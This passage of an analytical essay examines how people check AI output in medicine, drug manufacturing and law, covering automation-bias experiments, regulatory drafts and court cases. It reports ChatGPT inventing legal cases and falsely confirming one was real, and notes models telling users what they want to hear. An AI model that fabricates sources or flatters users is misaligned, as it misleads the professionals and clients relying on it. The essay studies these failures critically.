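Warnings about particular answers look more promising. The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic light based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice. Both groups had the same flawed advice, so this comparison is cleaner than the one in Pakistan. But the researchers had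 planted the errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves.

A better display can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small but important errors when they used the usual long list of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

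### Time pressure, rare errors and fluent wording

Time pressure seems to increase the size of mistakes more than their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. In about 7% of cases, bad advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. A time limit did not raise this rate, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their wrong estimates were further from the correct percentage.

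Effort affects how well people check AI advice, even without a deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with the help of AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Hospital software that accepts a model's dose with one click but requires a written reason for changing it probably discourages doctors from catching errors.

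The experiments also include far more errors than a doctor would meet in practice. Half of the advice was wrong on some cases in Pakistan, and three in ten answers were wrong in the study of articles, whereas the dosing model is wrong five times in 100. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human vigilance showing that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. A doctor on the ward may therefore miss a larger share of errors than the physicians in these trials, although there would be fewer to miss.

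People may become more alert after a visible failure, but not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote programs. Some programs contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and participants often missed these hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 that came a task later. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of an occasional reminder that the model makes mistakes will soon wear off.

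Fluent wording could plausibly lead people to trust wrong AI advice, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a surgeon said that a junior doctor's error usually comes with signs, such as an incomplete history or a hesitant voice, while an AI may give a wrong answer with confidence. Seventeen of the 22 professionals interviewed raised this worry. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested whether fluent language itself increases automation bias.

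### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on AI for long enough may also become worse at the task she is supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they started using such software.

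A later trial in Norway found no significant drop in doctors' detection of growths after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. Inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. For experienced doctors, the figure stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%. The change from the first period to the last was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

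The Norwegian trial was large enough to estimate how big a loss it could have missed. Its results are compatible with a drop in the odds of detection of at most 24% for experienced doctors and 21% for inexperienced ones, while the fall that Budzyń and colleagues found corresponds to a 27% drop. However, the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

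Neither result transfers easily to a doctor who uses a language model. A doctor doing a colonoscopy with AI still steers the instrument and watches the screen, so she keeps practising much of the skill, unlike a doctor who lets a model choose every dose.

### Blame for an error that people predictably miss

A doctor who misses an error in AI advice is not excused just because most doctors in her position would have missed it. We can predict that some drivers will read messages at the wheel, and we still blame each of them because each could have left the phone alone. Failing to notice an error while really looking for it is different, because people can't notice something just by deciding to.

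If the patient's kidney result was one click away and the doctor did not open it, she is to blame, like John, who did not read his booklet, even if half her colleagues would have done the same. If she opened it, compared the dose with the guide, and read a cited study that seemed to support the wrong answer, she did what a careful doctor does. Most of the dermatology physicians in that position also gave up a correct answer.

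Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance on AI by whether the person followed the judgment, their own or the AI's, that was more likely to be right given what could be known at the time. Researchers often use a different standard and call reliance appropriate if the person accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. By that standard, a patient who follows the best doctor in the world has relied on him inappropriately if his advice happens to be wrong. Blame, like reliance in Fok and Weld's account, should depend on what the person could have known when deciding.

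Because users predictably miss some wrong answers, whoever designed the task can be said to know that they will. If a ward's doctors ask the model 1,000 questions a month, about 50 answers are wrong, and an audit shows that the doctors catch 30 of them, then the hospital knows that about 20 wrong answers a month get past its doctors, although it doesn't know which. If it still treats each signature as proof of a successful check, it is relying on a safeguard that it knows is weak. The designer's fault is clearest when no user could do the required check. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders considered using AI to search video evidence, but checking its results would sometimes mean watching hours of footage, which is the job they wanted the AI to do.

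The hospital's fault does not cancel the doctor's, since both may have been careless. Telling doctors that the hospital will take the blame could make them check less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. If both the hospital and the doctor took reasonable care, the remaining errors may be accidents of the kind Simpson and Müller describe.

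Reasonable care requires the hospital to do more than send doctors on a course. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models, and those who received flawed advice still did markedly worse. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the course, but the hospital can only learn how many errors its own doctors still miss by testing them on the ward.

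## What regulators tell the human to check

Regulators often require a qualified person to check AI output, although experiments show that qualified people miss many errors. Such a rule helps only if it makes clear what to check, what to compare it with and how thoroughly to look. Official texts tend to be more precise about how to test a model than about how a person should check its output.

### Europe's draft rules for making medicines

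Drug manufacturers follow quality rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025, European regulators published a draft annex on artificial intelligence for these rules. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates.

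PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that rejects cracked vials would be an example. Such a model must not keep learning while in use, and it must give identical outputs for identical inputs. Models whose outputs might differ "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft also bars generative models and large language models from these uses.

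The draft presents the exclusion of language models as a consequence of these two conditions, but a language model can meet both. Its weights can stay fixed, and Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical completions from a language model after changing the software. The draft would still exclude that model because it explicitly excludes language models. Determinism is also a weak safeguard, because a deterministic tool can make the same mistake every time, as tool B did.

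The draft's testing requirements do more to protect patients. An expert in the process sets the acceptance criteria before testing begins, and may set different ones for different subgroups. The developers must not have used the test cases to build the model, and someone must check that the answers used to score it are correct, for instance by asking several experts independently. The criteria must also require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If a hospital applied this rule to the dosing model, the model would pass overall but might fail for patients with mechanical heart valves. But a manufacturer can apply the rule only if it knows how often its own staff make mistakes, and according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), most organisations have never measured this.

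For non-critical uses, the draft allows generative models and makes qualified, trained staff responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their intended use. It doesn't specify what staff should compare an output with or how closely they should check it. If an employee asks a model to summarise a month of customer complaints for a meeting, she can't tell from the draft whether to read all the complaints, a sample or none. This vagueness matters less when little is at stake, but a use can be more critical than it seems, for example if the summary leaves out a complaint about a mislabelled bottle.

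### Trading tests of the model for checks by a person

Two paragraphs of the draft deal with models that advise a human operator, who then makes the decision. Under paragraph 3.3, a manufacturer that has reduced its testing of such a model should describe the operator's responsibility in the model's intended use. It should also monitor the operator's training and consistency of performance, as it would for any other manual process. Under paragraph 10.5, it should keep records of the human review. Depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested, someone may need to review or test every output according to a procedure.

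Unlike most rules, this one treats the human checker as part of a process that can fail. But human review is a poor substitute for testing. Suppose full testing would lead the manufacturer to reduce a model's errors from 15 to five per 100 outputs. An operator who catches 60% of errors would then miss two. Without the testing, the model would still make 15 errors and she would miss six. She would have to catch 87% of them to miss only two.

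Monitoring her consistency would not reveal this, since an operator who approves every output is perfectly consistent. The manufacturer would have to put known errors among the outputs and count how many she finds. Drapeau recommends tests of this kind, such as whether a reviewer can detect an invented reference, or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. He would qualify a person only for a particular system, version and use, so she would be reassessed after a major software update. He compares this with tests of sterile production, in which manufacturers run the whole process with a growth medium in place of the drug, and the equipment and operators pass or fail together.

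Even an excellent reviewer will miss errors that can't be seen in any single output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of production problems. The quality team had to approve each rating, and each looked reasonable. But a comparison of several months of ratings showed that the tool always rated one site's problems low or medium, although some deserved a high rating. The tool's training data came from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated it low or medium.

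The quality team was already reviewing every output, which is the strictest measure in paragraph 10.5. Under another paragraph of the draft, manufacturers should monitor whether the incoming data still fall within the range the model is meant to handle, and that monitoring might have helped more.

### Europe's second thoughts

The ban on generative models in critical uses may not be in the final version. Bhandari reports that the draft attracted about 1,300 comments. In one, ISPE, a pharmaceutical industry association, asked regulators to set out what they expect of probabilistic models instead of excluding them. In a May 2026 interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of inspectors, said the drafters would decide whether to ask how a model affects patients and products, and how manufacturers can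 reduce the risk, instead of whether it is deterministic.

The EMA scheduled a workshop on this for 30 June and 1 July. Its questions to experts, listed in its *Good manufacturing practice*, suggest the agency is unsure how much a human check achieves. It asked what oversight people must still provide when a system has guardrails (controls that prevent, detect or contain bad outputs), and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

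The annex was still a draft in early November 2026. The agency plans to publish it in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting.

If the final version allows generative models in critical uses, its paragraphs on human operators will matter much more. Some of the draft's tests are hard to apply to such models, so manufacturers that use them will have to rely more on the operator. Drapeau points out that a manufacturer using an outside company's model may be unable to show that its test cases were absent from the training data, and may not notice when the vendor changes the model.

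### A company that did not check

On 2 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a Michigan homeopathic drug maker that had used AI output without adequate review. The letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), followed an inspection in October 2025 and has a section on inappropriate use of AI, as Manufacturing Chemist reports. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) calls this the first time the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its good manufacturing practice (GMP) obligations. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

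Purolea used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product. ECA Academy's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that the company apparently used these documents without further review. It adds that the FDA expects the company to review any document that AI helps to create. Drapeau notes that the FDA relied on an existing regulation about the duties of a manufacturer's quality unit. The company has since stopped making drugs.

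The reviewer's task in this case is fairly clear because she can compare the documents with the manufacturing regulations, but she has to start from the regulations. IntuitionLabs' *FDA First AI cGMP Warning Letter* reports that the company had distributed products without validating its manufacturing process as the law requires. When inspectors raised this, staff replied that the AI agent had never told them validation was required. A reviewer who looked in the company's documents for each step the regulations require would have found the omission, even though checking every sentence the agent wrote would not have exposed it.

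### Whether a doctor can "independently review the basis"

For software that advises doctors, the FDA's approach depends partly on whether the doctor can check the advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued in January, interprets a 2016 law that exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

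1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It is intended to let her "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The exemption is a trade much like the one in paragraph 3.3. If the professional can review the advice, the FDA does not regulate the software as a device. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

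- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is meant for;
- the data it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good they must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the general method, the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, with a warning if any data are missing or unexpected.

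The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. It covers what developers should disclose in much more detail than how doctors should use that information. A doctor could compare the patients in the studies with her own, for example, but the FDA sets no standard for how closely she should look or what to do if she is still unsure. The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible and does not require her to review anything.

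Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its advice. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a medical device, as is software that estimates whether a patient has been poisoned by digoxin, a heart drug, and recommends an antidote. Hospitals may still use such tools, but the FDA oversees them.

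Two law firms have criticised this part of the guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. More recent experiments support that concern better. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. This matters because the time available depends on the ward as well as the software. A doctor with 30 patients may be unable to review advice about a dose that is not due until tomorrow.

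### How much a description reveals about one answer

A description of the dosing model's data and method is the same whether the model recommends halving this patient's dose or keeping it, so the doctor cannot use the description to choose between the two. It can only help the doctor decide how far to trust the model in general.

The FDA's examples show that a general description is not enough. In one, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because the doctor does not know what information it used, how independent the test data were of the development data, or which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

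Another program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. A similar program for cancer drugs passes because it does both.

The doctor can check the cancer program's advice by opening the matching study and seeing whether its patients resemble hers. A generative model could also give her something to check by citing the relevant page of the dosing guide and the patient's latest kidney result. A list from the model of the variables that influenced its answer would be less useful, because models' accounts of their own answers are often incomplete. The FDA mentions AI among the methods a developer might describe, but Covington observes that the guidance does not address how generative tools for clinicians could meet the criteria.

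The dosing model might fail the third criterion too, because "halve the dose" is a specific treatment instruction. The FDA says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But the doctor is often trying to find out whether only one option is appropriate.

The aim that she not "rely primarily" on the advice is also hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. When she and the model disagree, the model is usually right, so she would make more mistakes by putting her own judgement first. The criterion makes better sense if she can consult the basis for the advice herself. If the model cites a page of the dosing guide that settles the question, she can rely on the guide rather than the model.

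### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers the overseer's abilities and powers in more detail. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard the output or stop the system.

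Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers who control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

Neither article applies yet. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to IntuitionLabs, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. Susan's ranking tool would belong to the first group. The dosing model would probably belong to the second if its developer sells it for dosing.

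Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do, but generally not which outputs to check or what to compare them with. Even if Susan were well trained, alert to automation bias and free to reject the ranking, she would see nothing wrong with a shortlist of 11 men and nine women. Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, such as by picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police and border uses. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

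A law that covers both exam marking and medical devices has to be somewhat vague. The Act leaves the detail to the developer's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. So whether the doctor gets a usable instruction will depend largely on what the developer writes and what the hospital adds.

### When a human decision "draws strongly" on a score

An overseer may have the authority to reject a system's output but almost never use it. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a December 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee sign each decision.

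A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about the score, it told her the number and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

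The court wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If it had treated only the lender as making a decision, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from the agency, and the lender could not have explained a score it did not calculate. The ruling therefore places duties on the organisation that has the information. Such scoring is lawful only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It also needs safeguards, such as a way to contest the result.

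The court did not define "draws strongly", and frequent agreement between a loan officer and a score does not prove that the officer draws strongly on the score. If both are usually right, they will usually agree anyway. A better test would be to have officers record a decision before they see the score, and then count how often they change it afterwards. The ruling is also awkward for good tools, because the more accurate a score is, the more reasonable it is to draw strongly on it, and the more likely it is to count legally as the decision.

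### Whether people can do what the rules assume

The table compares what the texts about checking require of the human.

| | What to check | Against what | How thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22, generative models in non-critical uses | Whether outputs suit their intended use | Not stated | Not stated |
| Draft Annex 22, paragraphs 3.3 and 10.5 | The model's outputs | Left to the manufacturer's procedure | Possibly every output |
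| FDA letter to Purolea | Documents written by AI | Manufacturing regulations | Every such document |
| FDA guidance on decision support | The basis of a recommendation | Sources and patient data that the developer discloses | Not stated |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Malfunctions and the meaning of outputs | Not stated | Two people for remote identification, otherwise not stated |

More detail would not satisfy Ben Green, who thinks that many oversight rules ask for something people cannot do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials must be free to overrule an algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

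1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. This protects the public only if the overseers can judge the algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes.
3. Research suggests that people generally cannot do this.
4. So the policies give a false sense of security, and they let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for flawed algorithms.

Green wants institutions to carry the burden instead. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan democratically.

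The third premise is the most open to question. Later experiments support it for many tasks, but how well people catch errors depends heavily on what they can compare the output with. Purolea's staff could have found the missing validation step by reading the regulations, while Susan had nothing comparable to consult.

Defenders of oversight rules can also reply that a person may be useful even if she misses most ordinary errors. She may know that the patient stopped taking his tablets last week, or notice that the model has recommended ten times the normal dose. If an error like that occurs once in 10,000 answers, it hardly affects the model's accuracy, but catching it could save a life. The rules also bind developers. Without a rule like Article 14, a company could sell a system that gives the user no practical way to override it.

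This is a good defence of keeping a person involved, but it does not justify treating her review as proof that an untested model is safe, which is Green's main concern. Paragraph 3.3 partly addresses that concern by requiring manufacturers to monitor how well the operator performs. However, it does not require evidence, before the model goes into use, that she can do the job.

A hospital could get that evidence by planting known errors in a trial. If its doctors caught all ten planted errors, their true detection rate could still be as low as 74%. They would have to catch about 30 in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of such errors. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

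If the doctors did badly, the hospital might still be able to keep the model, which is right more often than they are even when nobody checks it. But the hospital would have to defend that choice with the model's own test results, and could no longer cite the doctors' signatures as a safeguard.

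## Negligence: the lawyer and the doctor who relied on AI

A hospital that no longer counts its doctors' signatures as a safeguard may still have to defend those doctors in court. The usual claim against a professional who makes a harmful mistake is negligence. The person who sues generally has to prove four things:

1. **Duty:** the defendant owed her a duty of care, as doctors do to patients and lawyers do to clients.
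2. **Breach:** the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of care the law expects of a reasonable person or professional in the circumstances.
3. **Causation:** the breach caused the harm.
4. **Damage:** the harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

The stroke patient can easily prove duty and damage, so most of the argument would be about breach. But he could lose on causation even if the doctor was careless, because he normally has to show that proper care would probably have prevented the stroke. Suppose 2% of patients like him have a stroke within a year on the full dose, and 3% on half the dose. Two of every three strokes on the half dose would have happened anyway, so he would lose on those figures alone. The doctor also has a defence if she didn't read the dosing guide but it contained the same error as the model, because reading it would have changed nothing.

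### How professional custom shapes the standard of care

Courts often judge a professional by what others in the profession do. The classic English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use such drugs. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may reject a common practice that has no logical basis.

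If many responsible doctors follow a tested dosing model, a doctor who does the same can rely on *Bolam*. But if they all follow a model nobody has tested on patients like theirs, a judge might find that the practice has no logical basis.

Custom can also fall behind technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if they had heard the forecast on working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. In a 1947 case he suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. By that test, it is careless to skip a two-minute check that has a fair chance of preventing a stroke.

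American courts have traditionally given custom more weight in medicine than in shipping, but this may be changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges without binding them, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) reports that the restatement moves away from strict reliance on custom and invites courts to consider evidence-based guidelines even where common practice falls short of them. A doctor could then be at fault for ignoring an AI model that most of her colleagues also ignore. An executive at a malpractice insurer told the magazine that doctors could be seen as negligent for not using AI and careless for relying on it too heavily.

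### The lawyer who asked the chatbot

Most court decisions about professionals who relied on AI concern lawyers. They are usually about sanctions rather than negligence, so no client has to prove damage, but the courts consider a similar question about reasonable care. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as she knows after a reasonable inquiry.

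The best-known decision is *Mata v. Avianca*, issued in June 2023 by P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and then to provide supporting cases, which it made up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, read the court filing that cited them for style and signed it without looking up any of the cases.

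Schwartz searched for the full text of one of them, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that it was and that it was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases.

Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange, although it is often retold as the story of a lawyer deceived by a chatbot. In his first affidavit, he suggested that he had asked ChatGPT before giving the court the case. He later declared that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already strongly suspected that the case was fake. Castel took the changing explanations as evidence of bad faith.

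ChatGPT's answer was worthless as a check, no matter when Schwartz asked. A Korean newspaper column, *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (정, 2026), concludes that asking the AI again is not verification. ChatGPT's second answer came from the same source as the first, whereas Westlaw's records do not depend on what ChatGPT has written.

Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. Two weeks after the lawyers first cited the cases, the airline had reported that it could not find them. Castel said that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after that report.

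### What the English High Court requires

The English High Court stated the duty more fully in 2025, in a judgment on two cases of actual or suspected AI use. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey*, describes a barrister's written argument for a man who wanted a council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. The barrister cited a decision called *El Gendi*, which does not exist, and gave a reference number that belonged to a case about a charity's business rates.

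Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or argue in court. Her examples included the National Archives database of judgments and the government's database of legislation. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work.

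Carelessness alone is not contempt of court, which requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers. But a court can make a lawyer pay the costs her negligence caused. Sharp also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers understand these duties.

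The duty is easy to state because a search of the National Archives settles whether a court decided *El Gendi*. The lawyer doesn't need to know why the model produced the citation or whether it would do so again. At two minutes per search, checking a brief that cites 20 cases takes 40 minutes, and it is hard to imagine a reasonable lawyer skipping that check.

### The decisions of 2026

Courts now see such cases every day. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The database grew by about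 five decisions a day in both periods.

Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports Charlotin's finding that such cases have decreased this year. This is hard to reconcile with Vaquill's count of 361 American entries involving lawyers in 2026 by mid-October, compared with 207 in all of 2025. The decrease may have begun only recently.

The database does not show how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Many entries record only a warning, and most American entries concern people who represented themselves. Of 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction. The median financial penalty or award of fees was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000.

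Several decisions in 2026 concerned lawyers who had left the checking of their filings to someone else. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated or misrepresented authorities had broken Rule 11, though it released one of them from further sanctions. In June, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*, the two lawyers had not vetted the citations in briefs that unlicensed people wrote for them.

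Using a specialist tool does not help a lawyer either. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product of the company behind Westlaw, and the appeals court said that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX, 2026) argues that an often-cited study, which found many false or unsupported sources in such tools' answers, is now out of date. But a lower error rate would not excuse a lawyer from a two-minute check.

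Penalties depend heavily on what the lawyer does after someone finds the error. In August, the federal judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed erroneous arguments drafted by AI, because he appreciated the seriousness of what he had done. Five days later, an English disciplinary tribunal struck off a foreign lawyer named Kumar, who had used AI again after the first errors came to light. Nobody had accused him of dishonesty. He also had a criminal conviction, but Lee (2026) reports in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* that the tribunal said it would have struck him off for the AI use alone.

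Judges have also failed to notice invented cases. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia cancelled a trial court's order in a criminal case after finding false citations, and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

Some courts now have rules requiring citations to be checked. From January 2027, the federal appeals court in Denver will penalise lawyers who breach a new rule requiring them to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. Another American court rule, described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filings to include verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

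### Real cases and weak arguments

A lawyer can cite a real decision and still describe it falsely. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but the judge, Lori Will, points out that he had deleted the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions. The corrected brief still cited a real 2002 decision for a principle about company managers' financial interests that the decision does not contain.

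To find this error, someone had to open the decision and compare it with the brief, which might take an hour. Searching for the case's name would not have exposed the error. The lawyer had left the check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will held that the lawyer could not delegate the duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool he used. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself but spared the firm because it required experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

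His clients won the underlying dispute anyway, so they would struggle to sue him for negligence over the brief, because they could not show that it had caused them to lose the case. The court could sanction him without such proof.

A weak argument is harder to catch when it cites real cases accurately. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks a model why the landlord must return the deposit. The model offers an argument that a court in another state accepted, and describes that decision correctly. But two years ago an appeal court in the tenant's own state rejected the same argument. Checking the citations would not reveal this, because the model left out the appeal court's decision. A reasonable lawyer would search for later rulings on the point and find it.

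Speakers at a legal technology conference covered by the ABA Journal (2026) gave two reasons to expect this sort of error. One said language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and another said the models don't recognize weaknesses such as a case from the wrong jurisdiction. Schwartz made the first problem worse by asking only for cases that supported his side. He would have learned more by asking for the airline's best reply and then looking up the cases in it.

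Now suppose no court has decided the question. The argument about the deposit might persuade one judge in five, and the lawyer cannot look up in a database whether to make it. Castel notes that a court cannot sanction a lawyer under Rule 11 merely because her legal argument is wrong or unlikely to succeed. The argument must have no chance of success. So the client is left with a negligence claim, and he would probably have to show that a competent lawyer would have argued the case differently and probably won.

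Langham (2026), on the Maryland State Bar Association's website, tells lawyers to treat every AI document as a draft from a first-day clerk by "checking every citation, and verifying every argument". Lawyers can check every citation, but the instruction to verify every argument sets no standard for a good argument. A hospital's order to validate all AI output has the same fault. A court can more fairly ask whether the lawyer read the cases, looked for contrary decisions and considered the alternatives.

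### Four combinations of advice and response

The doctor is usually in the same position as a lawyer facing a question the courts haven't decided. She can check whether the dosing guide covers her patient, as a lawyer can look up a case, but no database lists the right dose for every patient the guide doesn't cover.

Lawyers who write about medical AI often separate the advice from the doctor's response. The model may recommend standard or non-standard care, and she may follow or reject its advice. Suppose the standard treatment for this patient is the full dose:

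| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Model recommends the full dose (standard)** | She gives standard care, with the model's support | She gives non-standard care, against the model's advice |
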